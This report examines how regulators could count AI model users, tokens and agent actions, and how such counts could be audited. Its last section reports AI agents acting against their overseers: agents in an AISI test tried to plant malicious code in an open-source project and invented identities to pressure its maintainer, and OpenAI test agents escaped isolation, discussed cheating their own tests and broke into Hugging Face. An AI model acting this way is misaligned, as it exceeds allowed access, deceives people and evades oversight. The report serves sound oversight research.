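Companies also publish figures in different units. In October 2025, OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week and that its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model, processed 6 billion tokens a minute. In the same month, Google reported over 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app and 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products.

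The two user figures cover different periods. If 100 million people use a service every day and another 200 million use it on one day a month, the service has 300 million monthly users but only about 147 million in a typical week. The monthly figure is accurate, but two thirds of the people it counts use the service only one day a month.

OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute come to about 259 trillion in a 30-day month, a fifth of Google's total. But Google's figure included its consumer products, while OpenAI's covered only the API, not ChatGPT. Neither total shows how many tasks people gave the models. If every task were like the example, 6 billion tokens would represent 87,000 tasks if the count includes cached input and 408,000 if it doesn't.

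### Counting the people a model reaches

Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it an input to which it responds. This includes people who ask a chatbot a question, upload a document for analysis or call a model from their own software, but not people who read an article written by AI or whose social media feed or spam filter uses the model. If indirect exposure counted, almost every internet user would be within the reach of every major model, and the measure would be useless for regulation.

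This definition is practical, but it leaves out some of the influence that worries Röttger and colleagues, who are mainly concerned about biases that spread through wide use. If a journalist uses a model to write an article with a million readers, under this definition the model has reached only one person. The definition also leaves out what the model is used for. A model that helps to run a power grid might have ten users, and Röttger and colleagues treat the risks of such uses as a separate subject.

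The table compares several ways of counting users. N is a minimum number of requests, and T is a period, such as a month.

| Measure | Advantages | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users who send a model more than N requests in T | Companies probably track it already, and most accounts belong to one person | Regulators have to choose N and T |
| Internet addresses that send more than N requests in T | Covers services that don't require an account | One person may use several addresses |
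| API customers who send more than N requests in T | Easy for the API's host to track | One customer may serve thousands of people |
| API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software) | None that the other measures lack | A customer can have many keys, and each may work with several models |
| Number of API requests | None that the other measures lack | One customer can send a great many |

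The choice of N can change the user count a lot. Suppose that, of 10 million people who try a model in a month, 4 million send one request, 5 million send between 2 and 20, and 1 million send more. The model has 6 million users if N is 1, but only 1 million if N is 20. Röttger and colleagues want N to be higher than 1, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

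To cover agents, the rule would have to specify whether it counts typed requests or calls to the model. The employee in the example typed one request, but the agent's software made ten calls to the model. With N set at 5, the employee would be a user if the company counted calls but not if it counted typed requests.

### Why not use public data or surveys?

Röttger and colleagues reject several public measures of a model's popularity because none gives a reasonable estimate of how many people use the model in a given month, or how many of those people are in the EU. These measures include downloads from Hugging Face (a website for sharing models), searches for the model's name, academic citations, news coverage, forum discussions and the number of developers who have bookmarked the model's code. Some are also easy to manipulate, and download counts don't exist for closed models, which developers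 don't release for others to run.

Surveys don't need companies to cooperate. But the AI Act regulates models, and most people know only the name of the product. A person who uses ChatGPT may not know which model or version answered. A survey could reasonably estimate the use of a product or family of models, but that wouldn't settle any one model's status under the Act. It would also need a large sample in every EU country, probably every month, because a model's use can rise or fall quickly.

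These are good reasons not to use a survey to classify models, but it could still be a rough check on the companies' figures. If companies reported 2 million EU users for all the models behind a product and a survey suggested 20 million, the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

### The reporting proposal

Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that companies report the figures. The duty would fall on whoever makes a model available to users, which may not be its developer. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service. The duty would also cover private services, such as a company's internal chatbot.

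Each month, a company would send the regulator a file with one line per model and three numbers:

- registered users of its apps and websites who sent the model more than N requests
- internet addresses from which unregistered users did so
- API customers who did so.

Under the proposal, the regulator would add up the figures for each model across all companies to account for API customers who serve many people. If a start-up's app used a model through OpenAI's API, OpenAI would count the start-up as one customer and the start-up would report its own users.

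Röttger and colleagues suggest exempting small companies from reporting. The reporting threshold would be in the thousands of users, counted across all the general-purpose models a company offers, and they expect hundreds of companies to meet it. A model's reach would affect its classification only at a much higher level, probably millions of users. They don't set exact numbers because nobody yet knows how many companies offer these models or how many people use each one. They would start the reporting several months before the thresholds took effect and use the first results to set them.

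The total would count some people more than once, such as those who use the same model through two companies. Röttger and colleagues consider the likely effect negligible but give no measurements. If half of a model's users reached it through two companies, 3 million reported users would be 2 million people. That difference could decide whether a model crosses a nearby threshold, although it would hardly matter for a model with 50 million users. Companies could remove duplicates by comparing their users' names or email addresses, but this would create a large privacy problem and correct only a modest error.

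The proposal also leaves out individuals who run a model on their own computers for their own use. Röttger and colleagues expect that there are too few of them to affect a count in the millions, and think it would be impractical to make them report. This is reasonable if the aim is to find models that influence public opinion. But the count would be a poor guide to the danger of an open model if the main risk were misuse by a few people, since they could run it privately.

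Even if regulators can count how many people a model reaches, they may not have suitable rules for models that reach many. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the AI Act's code of practice and found that its four main categories of risk all concerned advanced capabilities. Some of the draft's duties, such as documenting risk assessments, could also cover political or cultural bias, but others, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, do little about it. The researchers leave open whether the Act allows regulators to demand monthly user figures.

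### The threshold of 10,000 business users

The AI Act instead uses the number of business users, and presumes that a model has a high market impact once it has 10,000 of them in the EU. Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* lists this as one of seven criteria that the European Commission has to consider. The others are the number of individual users and the model's size, training data, compute, kinds of input and output, and capabilities.

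A business can count towards the 10,000 without using the model, because the provider only has to make it available. Suppose one model is available to 12,000 registered firms that never send it a request, and another has 30 million individual users in the EU but only 9,000 business customers. The presumption applies only to the first model. Under the proposal by Röttger and colleagues, the first model would have no users and the second at least 30 million. The Commission could still consider the 30 million, but the Annex doesn't say how much weight to give them.

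The business threshold has practical advantages, since a provider can check it against a customer list and doesn't need to know how many employees each customer has. But a list of registered businesses shows only how widely the provider has sold access, and a firm with one employee counts the same as one with 100,000.

### What monitoring software records about agents

User counts show very little about what agents do, because one person can start hundreds of agents and an agent can run on a schedule without anyone sending it a request. To learn what these agents do, a regulator would need records from the software that runs them.

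OpenTelemetry divides an agent's work into spans, which are timed records of single operations such as a model call or a tool call. The file-clearing task would normally produce 20 spans: one for starting the agent, ten for model calls and nine for tool calls.

By default, these records contain little about the content of the work. OpenTelemetry advises against automatically storing instructions, inputs and outputs, because they may be sensitive and take up a lot of space. Recording the details sent to a tool and the results it returns is also optional. The span for the deletion might therefore show only that the agent used a tool called "run_script", when it started and how long it took, much like the span for a harmless script.

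The conventions include three types of tool, but these don't separate actions from other tool calls. An "extension" runs on the agent's side, a "function" runs on the client's side, and a "datastore" lets the agent look up information. Extensions and functions can each read data or change something, so in the example you couldn't tell from the tool types alone which two of the nine calls had outside effects.

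The number of tool spans can also be wrong in either direction:

- Developers often write their own code to run tools, and the monitoring software may not detect it. OpenTelemetry encourages them to add the missing records by hand.
- Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to other software. Programs that monitor MCP may record a call that the agent's own software has already recorded, which could turn nine tool calls into 18. An identification number for each call would reveal the duplicates, but the conventions only recommend including it when it is available.
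- To save storage, a company may keep only a sample of its spans. If it kept one in 100 at random, multiplying by 100 would give a good estimate of a large total, but any particular deletion would have a 99 per cent chance of being absent from the record.

Counts of agents have similar problems. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide separate records for creating an agent and for invoking it (setting it to work). A company might create one agent and invoke it 1,000 times in a day. If each task took six minutes and the tasks were spread evenly, about four copies would be running at any moment. The company could report this as one agent, four agents or 1,000.

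When one agent hands work to another, both could record the handover, so the monitoring company Honeycomb advises that only the calling agent should record it. Honeycomb also advises giving each agent its own name. Unnamed agents appear in its display as "Unknown", so several could look like one.

These definitions may change, because OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions as in development. It has also moved them to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*. Existing monitoring software is supposed to keep using its old version unless a developer chooses the new one. Two departments of the same company could therefore record identical work differently, and a regulator adding up their figures would need to know which version each used.

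### Where one action ends and the next begins

A single action can appear in several records. An agent might publish a piece of code by typing a command, calling a tool or clicking a button in a browser, and each leaves a different trace. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) proposes converting these traces into a standard record, called a canonical runtime action. Wang works for a company that sells a product based on this method.

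The standard record has nine parts: the format version, the environment the agent ran in, the program or tool it used, the operation, the risk category, the systems affected, whether the action is reversible, the action's target, and technical details about how the software captured it. The software then hashes selected parts to produce the action's fingerprint. Wang's main purpose is to control approvals. If an agent rewrites a command after a manager approves it, the fingerprint should stay the same only if the new command does the same thing.

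A regulator could use such fingerprints to find duplicate records, but would have to choose carefully which parts to hash. If the hash included the environment and the program, which are both among the nine, the same publication would have one fingerprint when the agent typed a command and another when it used a browser. The definition also doesn't include the time of the action, so two identical payments an hour apart could have the same fingerprint, and counting distinct fingerprints would miss one of them. To count actions, the regulator would also need a time or serial number for each one.

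Neither approach settles how to count bulk actions. In the table, the count for the deleted files depends on how the agent deleted them.

| What the regulator counts | One script deletes 1,000 files | The agent deletes them one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, as in OpenTelemetry | 1 | 1,000 |
| Canonical actions, as in Wang | 1, if the target is the folder | 1,000, if each file is a target |
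| Files deleted | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only the last row stays the same, and the files are gone in both cases. A limit on tool calls would give developers a reason to have their agents write scripts, which would reduce the count without reducing the effect. But counting changed objects can also understate the effect, because deleting a single archive containing all 1,000 files would count as one change. Similarly, the email could count as one change or 40, since the agent sent one message and 40 people received it.

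A regulator could record both the number of calls that changed something and the number of objects they changed, which would be 2 and 1,040 in the example. A large gap between the two would show that an agent was working in bulk. Companies would still have to agree on a definition of an object for every kind of system. An object might be a file, a message, a payment or a customer's record.

### A legal count of automated acts

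Financial regulators already count the actions of automated systems. EU law identifies high-frequency trading partly by a firm's rate of messages, which are orders, quotes and cancellations. Under Article 19 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565, the rate is high if the firm sends an average of at least two messages a second about any single financial instrument on a trading venue, or at least four a second across all instruments on that venue. On a venue open for eight and a half hours a day, these thresholds equal 61,200 and 122,400 messages a day.

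The rule counts only messages about instruments with a liquid market, meaning that people trade them regularly and in volume. The messages must also come from trading on the firm's own account, unless the firm has arranged its trades to avoid that description. A firm leaves out messages from clients who trade through its connection to the venue. Counts of agents' actions will need a similar rule, because a cloud company may host agents that belong to thousands of customers.

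Trading messages are much easier to count than agents' actions because they have a standard format and all pass through the trading venue, which keeps its own record. If a firm asks, the venue has to provide a monthly estimate of the firm's average message rate, based on the previous 12 months. An agent's actions may be spread over an email service, a bank and a company's file store, none of which has a record of the whole task.

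Even this well-defined count measures only activity. An order for one share and an order for a million each count as one message. The limits also apply to each venue separately. A firm that sent one message a second about each of three instruments on each of ten venues, with different instruments on each venue, would send 30 messages a second without reaching either limit. An agent could similarly stay under a limit by dividing its work among several services, unless someone combined the services' records.

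## Checking deployment counts independently

A company that reports how many tokens its models processed, or how many actions its agents took, normally takes the figure from its own logs, so an outsider needs other evidence to confirm it. Most tests so far concern token billing, because customers pay by the token and a provider that overstates the count earns more.

### Why one text can have several token counts

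A customer can't be sure from an answer's text how many tokens it took, because software can split the same text in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* gives the example of "Damascus", which could be one token or four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). Only the provider sees which split the model produced. If the model wrote the word as one token and the provider reported four, the customer would pay four times as much for it.

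A provider could publish the probability that its model gives to each possible next token, which would let customers spot implausible splits but wouldn't remove the incentive to report too many tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) presents a quick way to find splits with more tokens that still look plausible, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of finding them. The paper recommends charging by the character, since anyone can count the characters in a visible text. This would settle most billing disputes, but a regulator estimating compute would still need the number of tokens, and text in other languages tends to take more tokens than English.

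Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for an auditor with access to the model's probabilities. The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, it estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, then updates a score that starts at 1:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

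The constant λ determines how much each answer moves the score, and the auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20. An honest provider's differences average zero, and its chance of ever passing 20 is at most 5 per cent. For a small Llama model, λ was 0.07, so a provider that added one token to every answer would multiply the score by about 1.07 each time and, ignoring random variation, pass 20 after about 45 answers.

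In tests on simulated providers, the auditor caught the dishonest ones within about 70 answers. It never flagged an honest provider in 150 audits of each model. The auditor can also use old bills that customers have saved, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit begins. But Artola Velasco and colleagues didn't test any commercial services. A company with a closed model would also have to let the auditor use the model.

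### Checking hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning can make up most of a bill. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini charged for 2,950 output tokens, of which the customer could see 326. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a way for an auditor to check the hidden tokens without reading all of them:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
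2. The provider hashes each token's embedding together with that of its block. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This structure is a hash tree, and the auditor receives the final hash.
3. The customer selects some of the blocks at random, by default 30 per cent of them, and a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider hands over the embeddings for these tokens and the neighbouring hashes in the tree. The auditor uses them to recalculate the final hash, which has to match. With 4,096 reasoning tokens, checking one token takes 12 neighbouring hashes.
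4. Two small neural networks judge whether the selected tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the visible answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor checks further blocks, and it flags the provider if it runs out of blocks without a pass.

The hash tree is meant to expose a provider that bills for more tokens than it recorded, and the embedding checks are meant to catch one that pads the record with irrelevant text. But *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) notes that commitments such as a hash tree don't prove that the provider ran the model faithfully.

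CoIn detected up to 94.7 per cent of inflated answers when the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one, but 40.1 per cent when only 10 per cent of the tokens were fake. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less to gain from such small inflation, but 10 per cent of a large company's bill can still be a lot of money.

Honest reasoning can also fail the checks, partly because it includes dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. In separate tests, the block-to-answer check wrongly rejected 12 per cent of honest samples and the token-to-block check wrongly rejected 17 per cent. Checking more blocks gives an honest provider another chance to pass but reveals more of the reasoning. On average, the auditor examined 38 to 49 per cent of an honest answer's blocks, depending on block size. Providers hide reasoning partly to stop rivals from copying their models,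 so they may not agree to reveal this much of it.

PALACE requires less cooperation for each audit. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the visible answer. The provider first releases examples that include the full reasoning, from which the predictor learns how long the model usually reasons about different kinds of question. The auditor then compares the predictions with the bill. The table shows the results for a predictor with 3 billion parameters.

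| Subject | Predictions within 33 per cent of the true length | Average error for one answer | Error in the total for all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 87% | 18% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Coding | 60% | 35% | 6% |
| Medicine | 59% | 34% | 14% |

The errors are too large for checking a single bill. Totals are more accurate because many errors cancel out, but a provider that added 10 per cent to all its medical answers could still go unnoticed. A larger sample might not help much, since the error left in a total is probably a consistent bias in the predictor. The tests also used DeepSeek models whose reasoning is public, so the errors could differ for a commercial model that hides its reasoning.

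Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that audits relying on the provider's own records, such as CoIn and PALACE, can miss large inflation in token counts.

### Receipts held by several parties

An auditor can rely less on the provider if other companies keep their own evidence of each call. Many agents reach models through a broker, a company that passes each request to one of several providers. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system that uses this arrangement.

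The customer signs an authorisation that limits the number of calls, the tokens and the cost. Whenever a call passes from the agent's software to the broker, or from the broker to the provider, both sides sign and keep a record of the handover. The provider then signs a receipt with the charge and separate counts for new input, cached input, reasoning and output. The auditor requires exactly one receipt for each call that a provider accepted.

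Suppose an agent makes two calls that cost the same, and the broker charges for one of them twice and omits the other. The total is right, and each charge has a genuine receipt. The auditor can still discover the problem if the provider submits its record of the missing handover.

In a prototype with five models, the version with signed receipts ran at 94 to 107 per cent of normal speed and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. A signature shows only that the provider stands by its token count, so Du and colleagues also include options for proving the count with secure hardware or cryptography. The system's guarantees apply only to the evidence the auditor receives, so if the provider, the broker and the agent's operator all hide a call, the auditor cannot detect it. The system also accepts unnecessary calls, as long as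 they were within the customer's limits and the bill was correct.

### Why low counts are harder to catch

A regulator may worry that a company has understated its use to stay below a reporting threshold or to conceal a service. Methods that detect over-reporting don't by themselves detect such understatement.

A billing audit starts with a call that somebody already knows about, so if a provider left a tenth of its calls out of a report to the regulator, the auditor could check every reported call and find nothing wrong. Similarly, CoIn might accept a reasoning record even if the provider had removed some genuine blocks before building the hash tree, because the remaining blocks would still fit the answer.

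Some tests also look for errors in only one direction. In the statistical test, counts that are too low reduce the score. If a provider reported one token too few in every answer and λ was 0.07, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.04 after 45 answers, and the auditor would never raise an alarm. An auditor could reverse the formula to look for low counts, and PALACE's predictions could also flag a suspiciously low figure, but neither method would find a call that was missing altogether.

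Customers' invoices give the regulator a minimum for the number of tokens a provider processed. If a provider reported 100 trillion tokens a month and its invoices added up to 130 trillion, the report would be wrong unless the two used different definitions. A provider may want to report fewer tokens to the regulator, but it would lose revenue if it reduced its bills to match.

A regulator could also use receipts to look for missing calls. The provider would commit to a complete list of its calls for the month, and the regulator would check whether a random sample of customers' receipts appeared on it. If the provider had left out 5 per cent of the calls at random, a sample of 59 receipts would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing call. But a dishonest provider would choose which calls to omit more carefully, and might leave out those from free users who never receive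 a bill, a customer that had agreed to keep quiet, or its own staff.

### How many tokens the chips can produce

The chips themselves limit how many tokens a company can process. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so

tokens a day = chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400 / (2 × active parameters)

If 10,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and run at 10 per cent utilisation, together they perform 8.6 × 10^22 operations a day. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the chips can process about 430 billion tokens a day. This estimate requires only a reliable chip count and some knowledge of the model, so it can be made without the provider's logs.

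The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one part of the example.

| Change | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| None | 430 billion |
| Utilisation of 2 per cent | 86 billion |
| Utilisation of 40 per cent | 1.7 trillion |
| Half the time reading input at 40 per cent, half writing output at 5 per cent | 970 billion, including 110 billion of output |
| Cached tokens added, in the same proportion as in the earlier file-clearing task | 2.0 trillion |
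| 10 billion active parameters | 4.3 trillion |

Utilisation varies because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory each time it writes a token, and it can spend most of its time waiting for them unless it serves many requests together. Reading a prompt is more efficient because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens at once. A service that summarises long documents may therefore process far more tokens than one that writes long answers, even with the same chips and model.

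Because of caching, the model had to process only 14,700 of the 68,700 tokens in the file-clearing task. A verifier should therefore compare the chips' capacity with new input and output tokens only, and needs receipts that list these separately, like TokenProv's.

By the formula, Google would need about a million of the chips in the example to process its reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 200,000 if four fifths of the tokens were cached. Its models may also have far more or fewer than 100 billion active parameters, so an outsider can say little about whether the reported figure is right.

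The formula is most useful for catching extreme claims. At 100 per cent utilisation, which no real service reaches, the 10,000 chips could process 4.3 trillion tokens a day, or 8.6 trillion with 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. An operator that claimed 20 trillion new tokens a day would be wrong about the tokens, the chips or the model. Very long texts lower the real limit, because comparing tokens with each other takes extra operations.

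A low figure is much harder to refute. If the operator reported 100 billion tokens a day, that would imply a utilisation of 2.3 per cent. The operator might have hidden most of its use, or it might have had few customers. Power readings could show whether the chips were mostly idle, but not whether they were inefficient.

An operator could also hide training within this range, as it could in a budget of chip-hours. If it reported 430 billion tokens a day at 10 per cent utilisation but actually achieved 20 per cent, half of its 10,000 chips would be free for other work.

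### Signed logs of actions

Computing capacity is even less reliable for estimating the number of actions. If the 430 billion tokens a day all went to tasks like the file-clearing one, the agents could complete about 29 million tasks with 260 million tool calls. Each task would change 1,040 things through two of its tool calls. The same tokens could therefore correspond to 59 million actions if we count the tool calls that change something, or 31 billion if we count each change. To count actions, a verifier needs records of the actions themselves.

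Agent services can inflate their counts too. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could report tool calls that never happened, or have its agents make pointless ones. Customers can't easily tell how many calls there should be, because the number varies even when the same agent repeats the same task. The paper proposes ways to audit these calls but doesn't test those methods.

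Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested a system of signed logs on a prototype online shop they built with five agents. Each agent signs a record of every operation, and the records go into an append-only log based on a hash tree. Changing or deleting a record later would change the final hash.

A hash tree can't show that a record is missing if the record never reached the log, so the prototype also checks for gaps. A statistical model learned the usual sequence of steps from 8,000 normal interactions. For instance, an agent that handles orders normally starts, validates the order, routes it and confirms it. If the routing record is missing, the sequence is unlikely under the model and the system raises an alarm.

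The prototype detected 98.7 per cent of forged records, 99.1 per cent of replayed ones and 92.3 per cent of omissions. A simpler method that checked just the number of records had caught only 71 per cent of omissions, because many agents naturally work in bursts. Most of the omissions that the final version missed involved unfamiliar behaviour, such as new ways of retrying a failed step.

These results are less reassuring when the company itself is under investigation. Pathak and Jain assume that attackers can't obtain the signing keys, which is reasonable for a faulty agent or an outside hacker. But the company controls the keys and could sign false records. It could also run some agents without logging them. If the company had always left out a certain kind of action, the statistical model would treat the gap as normal.

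A regulator could require the final hash every hour, so that the company couldn't rewrite the log before an inspection. The company could still leave things out, but it would have to decide what to leave out at the time, which is harder than editing the log once it knows what inspectors are looking for.

### Records from the services that agents use

When an agent sends a payment, the bank keeps a record that the agent's operator can't alter. Mail servers, online shops and websites that store code also keep such records. An auditor could compare a sample of these records with the operator's log.

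Suppose several outside services provide records of 500 actions, and 450 of these, or 90 per cent, appear in the operator's log. If the log contains 900,000 actions in total and is equally complete elsewhere, the true number is about 1 million. This estimate works for accidental gaps, such as those caused by a faulty logging program. A dishonest operator that knew which services were cooperating could log those actions perfectly and hide the others, so the auditor should keep the choice of services secret.

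Matching the records requires a common format, such as Wang's standard action records. He tested them on 96 scenarios, each in four versions: a typed command, a tool call, a browser action and a trace from an agent platform. His method recognised the same action when its form changed, while simple rules based on the text of the command did not. The test was small and run by the method's designer, and his company kept its full commercial software out of the published version. He also warns that a service might supply a record that somebody has cleaned up.

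The largest gap is that a service may not know when an agent took an action. An agent often works through an employee's account, so its email looks like one the employee sent. The auditor can use the mail server to check an email that the operator has logged, but can't count all the agent's emails from the server alone. Services would need a reliable way to identify agents, and a company that wanted to hide its agents would have a reason not to use it.

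Privacy is another obstacle. A bank can't simply hand its customers' payments to an AI regulator. It might compare hashes of the payments instead, but both sides would have to record the details in exactly the same way, and the regulator would still need legal authority to ask.

### Embedded auditors and gateways

An embedded auditor works inside the company and can examine its systems directly. To test whether a log is complete, the auditor has to draw a sample from outside the log. It could pick machines and times at random, watch what the agents do, and then look for those actions in the log. If it observed 3,000 actions and found all of them in the log, it could be 95 per cent confident that the log was missing less than 0.1 per cent of actions.

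This figure comes from sampling theory, not from a trial in a working company, and it assumes the auditor can choose from every machine. Even then, 0.1 per cent of 260 million tool calls a day is 260,000. The company might also change its behaviour when it knew the auditor was watching, or keep some machines off the list.

A gateway avoids sampling by making every tool call pass through one point, which records the call and can block it. Pathak and Jain compared a central gateway with their own system. They introduced rule violations into the online shop, such as sending European customers' data to the wrong country. The gateway prevented 89.4 per cent of them and took 340 milliseconds to act, while their own system prevented 98.3 per cent and took 127 milliseconds. The test measured how well each system enforced rules, so it doesn't show how accurately a gateway counts.

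A gateway's count is complete only if agents have no other route to their tools. The company would have to block direct connections, including those made by programs that the agents write. The gateway may also miss what a script does after the call that starts it. If everything runs through one point, a fault there could stop all the agents or leave a gap in the whole record.

If the company runs the gateway, the regulator is again relying on the company's records. An independent operator would be more credible, but it would see confidential data, and companies would need to trust its security.

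### Private and internal use

All these methods work best when a company sells a service to outside customers. They are much weaker for open models that people run privately and for developers' use of their own models.

| Method | Evidence so far | Open models run privately | Developers' internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, append-only logs | Tested on a five-agent prototype | Missed unless the user installs the logging software | Missed unless the developer logs its own agents |
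| Outside services' records | Small test of record matching; wider use is a proposal | Some actions are visible, but the service may take them for a person's | Misses work that stays inside the developer's systems |
| Embedded auditor | Proposal based on sampling theory | Missed | Covers the machines that the developer lets the auditor see |
| Gateway | Tested for blocking violations, not for counting | Missed unless the user connects to it | Covers agents that have no other route to their tools |

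Private use can be substantial. A single server with eight of the chips in the earlier example could process about 350 million tokens a day with a model of 100 billion active parameters, enough for over 23,000 tasks like the file-clearing one. The server has no outside customers to keep receipts, and most chip registers don't cover servers that small. A regulator might notice the effects on other services, such as thousands of similar messages, but couldn't easily connect them to one model or operator.

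Internal use is easier to find because a large developer's chips are in known data centres, but it is hard to tell what happened to the capacity that customers didn't use. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, enough for 4.3 trillion tokens a day under the original assumptions, and its customers' receipts account for 2 trillion. The other 2.3 trillion could be internal agents writing code, attempts generated during reinforcement learning, or unused capacity. Even if the developer confirmed that internal agents had processed all 2.3 trillion, the token count wouldn't show what those agents had done.

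Of the four methods, an embedded auditor and a gateway offer the best chance of counting internal actions, because neither relies on records held by outside customers or services. Both require the developer's consent or a legal duty to admit them. For open models on private machines, there may be no company that could give consent or be bound by such a duty.

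## How well action counts track harm

Even if a verifier could count every action a company's agents took, despite the difficulty of getting complete logs and deciding where one action ends, it would still have to work out how much harm those actions did or could have done. Two incidents in July 2026 offer some evidence about how counts relate to harm, because the investigators published both counts of the agents' activity and descriptions of the results.

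### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents based on seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks, over 122 runs. To see the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

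| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **10 (8%)** | **19** | **0.16** |

The overall rate of 8 per cent is too low for Mythos 5 and too high for the other five models. Their observed rate of zero is also uncertain. If they misbehaved in 5 per cent of runs, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing 44 clean runs.

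These rates don't show how serious the actions were. In a mild case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. In a serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained effort by one agent and were not separate incidents. The count therefore also depends on how AISI separated one action from the next.

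Counting only harmful outcomes would have missed this incident, because the maintainer refused the code and AISI found no real-world harm. However, AISI reported that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

The 8 per cent figure also can't be applied to ordinary use. Besides the open internet and the missing filters, some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI says it doesn't yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

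### Seventy thousand messages

The other incident was much larger. OpenAI was testing agents on security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but many found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned message board, and some then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

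The agents averaged 58 messages each, but that figure doesn't show how much damage they did. Before the attack, most of the activity on the board concerned ways to cheat in the agents' own test. During the attack, a few agents made the decisive advances. One found the first way in, and another was the first to run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers. The messages reporting those two steps mattered more than thousands of others. The investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach, so there is no measure of damage to compare with METR's detailed counts.

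The message rate tracked the timing of the attack for a while. It peaked on 11 July, when about 60 per cent of the messages concerned Hugging Face, by METR's estimate. It then dropped sharply towards the end of 13 July. But OpenAI has said that agents kept compromising its own systems after that date, so someone watching only this board might have concluded too early that the danger was over.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. About 58 per cent of the agents that used the board joined. Of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments, and if the total was 20,000, 3.5 per cent of them joined.

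### Why harm and volume come apart

A rough formula for the harm to expect from one kind of action is

expected harm = number of actions × chance that one goes wrong × damage when it does

Suppose agents edit a million files, one edit in 10,000 goes wrong, and each mistake costs $10 to repair. The expected harm is $1,000. If agents also make 100 payments of $1 million, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost, the expected harm from the payments is $100,000. That is 100 times the expected harm from the edits, even though there are 10,000 times as many edits.

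Real activity is probably just as uneven. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to assess 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers' agents. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and most of those were presumably harmless too. The total therefore consists mostly of actions that could hardly have done lasting damage.

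The formula gives an average, which can mislead when many agents run on the same model. If 1,000 copies of an agent each have a 1 per cent chance of making a wrong payment on any day, and their errors are independent, they will make about 10 wrong payments a day and rarely more than 20. If the copies instead all fail in the same circumstances, they may make none for 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. Both cases average 10 a day, but a bank that can easily correct 10 payments might not cope with 1,000 at once.

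Stein (2026) warns in *How are AI agents used?* that one faulty update to a widely used model could cause such failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. In the Hugging Face attack, 90 per cent of the agents took part, which shows how similarly agents can behave. Their common training is only part of the explanation, because they were also persuading each other on the board.

Permissions can matter more than the number of actions or agents. An agent with full access to a database can delete it in one call, which an agent with read-only access can't do in any number of calls. Stein cites cases in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and traces these incidents to the tools the agents had.

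### The problem with rates

A regulator might ask for harmful actions as a share of all actions, so that a large company doesn't look dangerous merely because it is large. However, an operator can lower this share without reducing harm by adding harmless actions. If its agents take a million actions and 50 are harmful, the rate is 50 per million. If the operator also had them run nine trivial status checks for each of those actions, the rate would fall to 5 per million, even though there would still be 50 harmful actions and the report would contain no false statement.

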